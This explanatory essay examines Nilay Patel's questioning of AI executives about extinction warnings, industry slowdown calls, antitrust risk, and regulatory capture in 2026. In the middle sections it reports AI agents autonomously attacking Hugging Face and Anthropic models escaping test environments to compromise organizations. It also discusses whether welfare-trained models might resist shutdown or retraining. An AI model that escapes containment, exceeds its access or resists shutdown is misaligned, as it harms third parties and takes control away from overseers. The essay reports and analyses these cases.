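Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Such statements would be a strange way for a company to promote itself shortly before a stock offering. Hubinger had also given similar warnings since at least 2022, before Claude was on the market.

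Coxon and Hubinger make it hard to believe that the fear is only marketing. But they are researchers, and their sincerity does not explain why a chief executive or a publicity department repeats a warning at a particular moment.

### Whether the warnings are true

Newton accepts much of the case against the companies. He calls them "flawed messengers" and says that people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture. He also thinks that Anthropic's sense of doom attracts talent. But he still thinks people should take the warnings seriously, and *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (Newton, 2026) says in its subheading that it would be "foolish to ignore them". Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so by his own reasoning readers should judge his argument by its merits. The argument is sound, because a danger can be real even when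 a conflict of interest gives us reason to trust the person warning of it less.

One way around the conflict of interest is to listen to people who don't work for the labs. Bengio, who stayed in academia when many of his peers went to technology companies, is now one of the most prominent people warning of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about superintelligence long before ChatGPT, wanted governments to ban frontier development and to be willing to bomb data centers that broke the ban, which seems unlikely to help anyone sell AI products. Other experts of similar standing disagree, including Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and thinks the fear of superintelligence is misplaced. The outsiders' warnings show that the companies didn't invent the concern, but they don't establish how large the risk is.

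Incidents are better evidence than anyone's reputation. In 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) reports that OpenAI investigated the attack, announced changes to its testing and monitoring, and gave outside researchers access to information about it. Anthropic's models also broke out of isolated test environments and compromised at least three organizations, and Anthropic hired METR to investigate.

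Outsiders could study these events only because the companies let them, and as Newton points out, OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did. An attack on one company is very far from human extinction. But nobody has to trust Altman or Amodei to see that their companies' agents did things they were not supposed to do. Patel had called this the bigger problem in 2024.

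## How does Patel question executives who ask for regulation or a slowdown?

Several of the executives who warn of catastrophe also want governments to regulate them, and in September 2026 some said the whole industry should slow down. Patel raised this with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI that month, asking him which dangers were real and whether the usual plan for dealing with them could work.

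### The call to slow down

By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that they wanted government help because no lab could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

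In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Huamani (2026) called the most detailed plan from any of the executives in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Under the plan, frontier labs would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The US and other democratic governments would help the labs coordinate and try to work with authoritarian governments, though Amodei admitted that getting China to cooperate would be hard.

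Sam Altman supported pacing, and OpenAI promised evaluators the same access. Days before Amodei's essay, his company had called for mandatory national safety requirements. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also backed a slowdown. According to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg refused to join, citing liability and competition.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Kahn reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026) that Trump resisted the calls for a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic after the essay came out.

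### Three questions for Suleyman

Patel's interview with Suleyman came out on September 17. Introducing The Verge's *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, he called the "spiraling debate" about AI safety and regulation the biggest story in tech. He had three questions:

- What does Suleyman think is "real and not" in AI safety?
- Is "the concept of alignment itself" up to the task?
- Does the industry need to slow down "before it kills us all"?

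In 2023, Patel wondered whether talk of extinction was a distraction. This time he included extinction in his question. But "kills us all" has some of his usual exaggeration, and by asking what is real, he assumes that some of the fears are not.

The question about alignment is the hardest for an executive to answer. An executive can easily agree that the dangers are real and that everyone should slow down without knowing what to do with the extra time. A delay gives researchers time to learn how to align very capable models, but if such models cannot be aligned, it only postpones the problem.

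Suleyman had stated much of his position publicly in the days before the episode. On September 14, he told Fortune that "now's the time" for the top labs to coordinate on safety. According to *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), he meant that companies should disclose to third parties how capable their models are. This is much less than a slowdown, since a lab could make these disclosures and still train its next model as fast as it liked.

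On alignment, Suleyman mainly criticized Anthropic. He complained to Patel in June that Anthropic talks about Claude as though it were conscious. In September he published an essay on "model welfare", the idea that AI systems might have interests that people should respect. He told Reuters that he shared Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely but saw risks in training Claude on ideas about consciousness and welfare (Dastin, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness*, 2026). He thought such training could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, 2026). CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* quotes him as calling attempts to develop conscious AI "catastrophic" for humanity.

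The worry is presumably that a model trained to think it has interests will protect them, for example by resisting shutdown or retraining. Suleyman also says flatly that AIs are not conscious, but an unconscious model could still learn to act as if it had something to lose. Researchers could test this by training similar models with and without the material about welfare and comparing how often they resist shutdown.

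Even if Suleyman is right about Claude, he has shown only that one company chose a bad way to train its model, which doesn't answer Patel's question about alignment. Microsoft competes with Anthropic, so listeners have the same reason to be wary of Suleyman's criticism as of Anthropic's warnings. The phrase "Anthropic is making it worse" in the episode's full title is Suleyman's view and is not evidence that Patel shares it.

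### A safety pact or a cartel?

The show notes link to two Verge articles, "Is Big Tech's AI slowdown a safety pact or a cartel?" and "A brief history of AI executives calling for regulation". The notes don't list the authors, so neither article is evidence of what Patel thinks. But the first headline points to a serious legal problem, which is that a slowdown by Big Tech companies could be a cartel.

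Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without asking whether the companies meant well. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected public safety. AI labs that agreed among themselves to delay new models would probably have to make a similar argument.

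Before the calls for a slowdown, the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that joint testing and information sharing could reduce catastrophic risks, but that labs might avoid even clearly beneficial cooperation for fear of antitrust scrutiny. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, he warned that antitrust law might prevent it (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). By September other specialists shared his concern, according to the French technology site Clubic (Loupia, *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, 2026).

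Two days after Patel's interview came out, Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) described a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs said they did not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Their position follows a long-standing distinction in antitrust law, which generally lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would hurt their rivals. So the labs may jointly ask the government to slow them all down, but they risk breaking the law if they agree among themselves to slow down.

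Congress could remove the risk by authorizing an agreement, and the labs have asked for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They have reason to be suspicious of a broad exemption, because companies allowed to discuss when to release models could also discuss prices or customers. A narrow exemption, such as one covering only the sharing of safety test results, would be easier to defend. Suleyman's plan for disclosure to third parties is probably safer than a pause because it doesn't require companies to promise to produce less.

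The lawsuit's argument resembles Zuckerberg's, which makes his refusal look more principled. Staying out of the agreement was also convenient for him, because it left Meta free to build as fast as it wanted.

### Who decides that a model is too dangerous?

The government had already ordered a halt in June 2026, when Anthropic cut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response. On June 18, Patel invited Hayden Field, The Verge's senior AI reporter, onto Decoder to explain what had happened.

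Patel treated this mainly as a reporting question. In his introduction to The Verge's *Who decides when AI is too dangerous?*, he said both sides had scrambled through the weekend to figure out what had happened and how they might resolve it. He asked Field to walk him through the timeline and "what it all means", but did not say who should decide.

Field also explained the dispute on The Vergecast. The notes for The Verge's *The Mythos mess and your AI questions, answered* include a joke that Fable 5 may or may not be "far too dangerous" for the public. They don't mention Patel, so the joke isn't evidence of his views. But it fairly describes the public's position. People had heard from a company with a product to sell and an administration feuding with it, and they had little way to check either one's claims.

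In the spring, Anthropic decided that an earlier model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to release. In June the White House made such a decision for the company. A company may hide a danger to protect its revenue or exaggerate one to look important, and an administration may ignore a danger to beat China or use safety as a pretext to punish a company it dislikes. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that until Congress acts, the government can suspend developers' flagship products with little notice. A law could at least set out in advance what makes a model too dangerous, who tests for it, and how a company can appeal.

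The order also makes it harder to argue that Anthropic controls its regulators. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, notes that the White House shutdown came within six months of the company publishing a 19,000-word essay of warnings. If Anthropic hoped the warnings would win it friendly treatment, they failed badly. But the order gave Anthropic an ordinary business reason to want legislation, because a predictable rule is easier to deal with than a sudden order.

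### Testing the regulatory capture argument

The best evidence of regulatory capture is that some companies supported regulation much more before anyone drafted specific rules. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for national and international regulation, including revocable government licenses for sufficiently capable models (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #12*). A licensing system can protect established companies, because a newcomer needs permission to compete with them. That September, technology executives at a Senate meeting raised their hands in favor of regulation. Soon afterward, industry leaders warned that rules would stifle innovation and threaten America's position against China (Fortune, 2023).

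In 2024, California considered SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI companies to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says large parts of the industry fought even this modest bill "with all their might". It cites an August 2024 Verge article in which an OpenAI executive said the bill might slow progress. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws, arguing that overly burdensome laws would help China.

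By September 2026, OpenAI was again asking for mandatory rules. It also said it would continue to support state legislation that "strengthens the broader AI safety ecosystem", which leaves OpenAI to decide which bills qualify. The reversals make it reasonable to ask whether OpenAI would support rules it didn't write. They give less reason to doubt Anthropic, which endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 while OpenAI was trying to avoid state rules.

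But the laws that states have passed are poorly suited to keeping out rivals. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) explains that the act's main duties fall on large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2027, these developers, but not a startup with ten employees, must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

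The threshold only partly solves the problem. A challenger that has just reached $500 million has the same duties as OpenAI but much less money for lawyers and evaluators. A federal law that overrode state laws could also be much more favorable to the leading labs. Whether a proposal amounts to capture depends on whom it covers, what it costs them, whether it replaces stricter laws, and who chooses the evaluators.

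Opponents of regulation use the capture argument too. Vice President JD Vance has said that AI companies are "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That October, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

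Vance's question is a good one, but it does not imply that governments should do nothing. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, is just as suspicious of the companies but concludes that governments should act. He thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, and he thinks nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Patel is probably closer to Noah than to Sacks, though he doesn't seem to have proposed AI safety rules of his own. He doesn't object to regulation in general. In a 2014 essay for The Verge, he argued that the government should regulate internet providers as utilities. His argument against camera glasses was about what companies should build, not what the law should forbid. He may not need to propose legislation, since his job is to question the people who want it. But unless he says which rules he would accept, it is hard to know what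 could satisfy him.

### What the companies did next

On November 30, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for anyone else. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei (November 2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

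Because Anthropic acted alone, its training delay avoids the problem of competitors agreeing to limit output. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its rivals did not have to stop.

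By December 2, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarizes their proposals. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said labs should prove that their safety measures work before building smarter systems.

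Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. But the pause would set the leading labs back the most, because their models are the most useful for building better ones, and a rival further behind could use the time to catch up. Anthropic would also have to wait at least four times as long as the 14 days it has chosen for itself. The audits are easier to suspect of regulatory capture, since a large company can afford them more easily than a small one.
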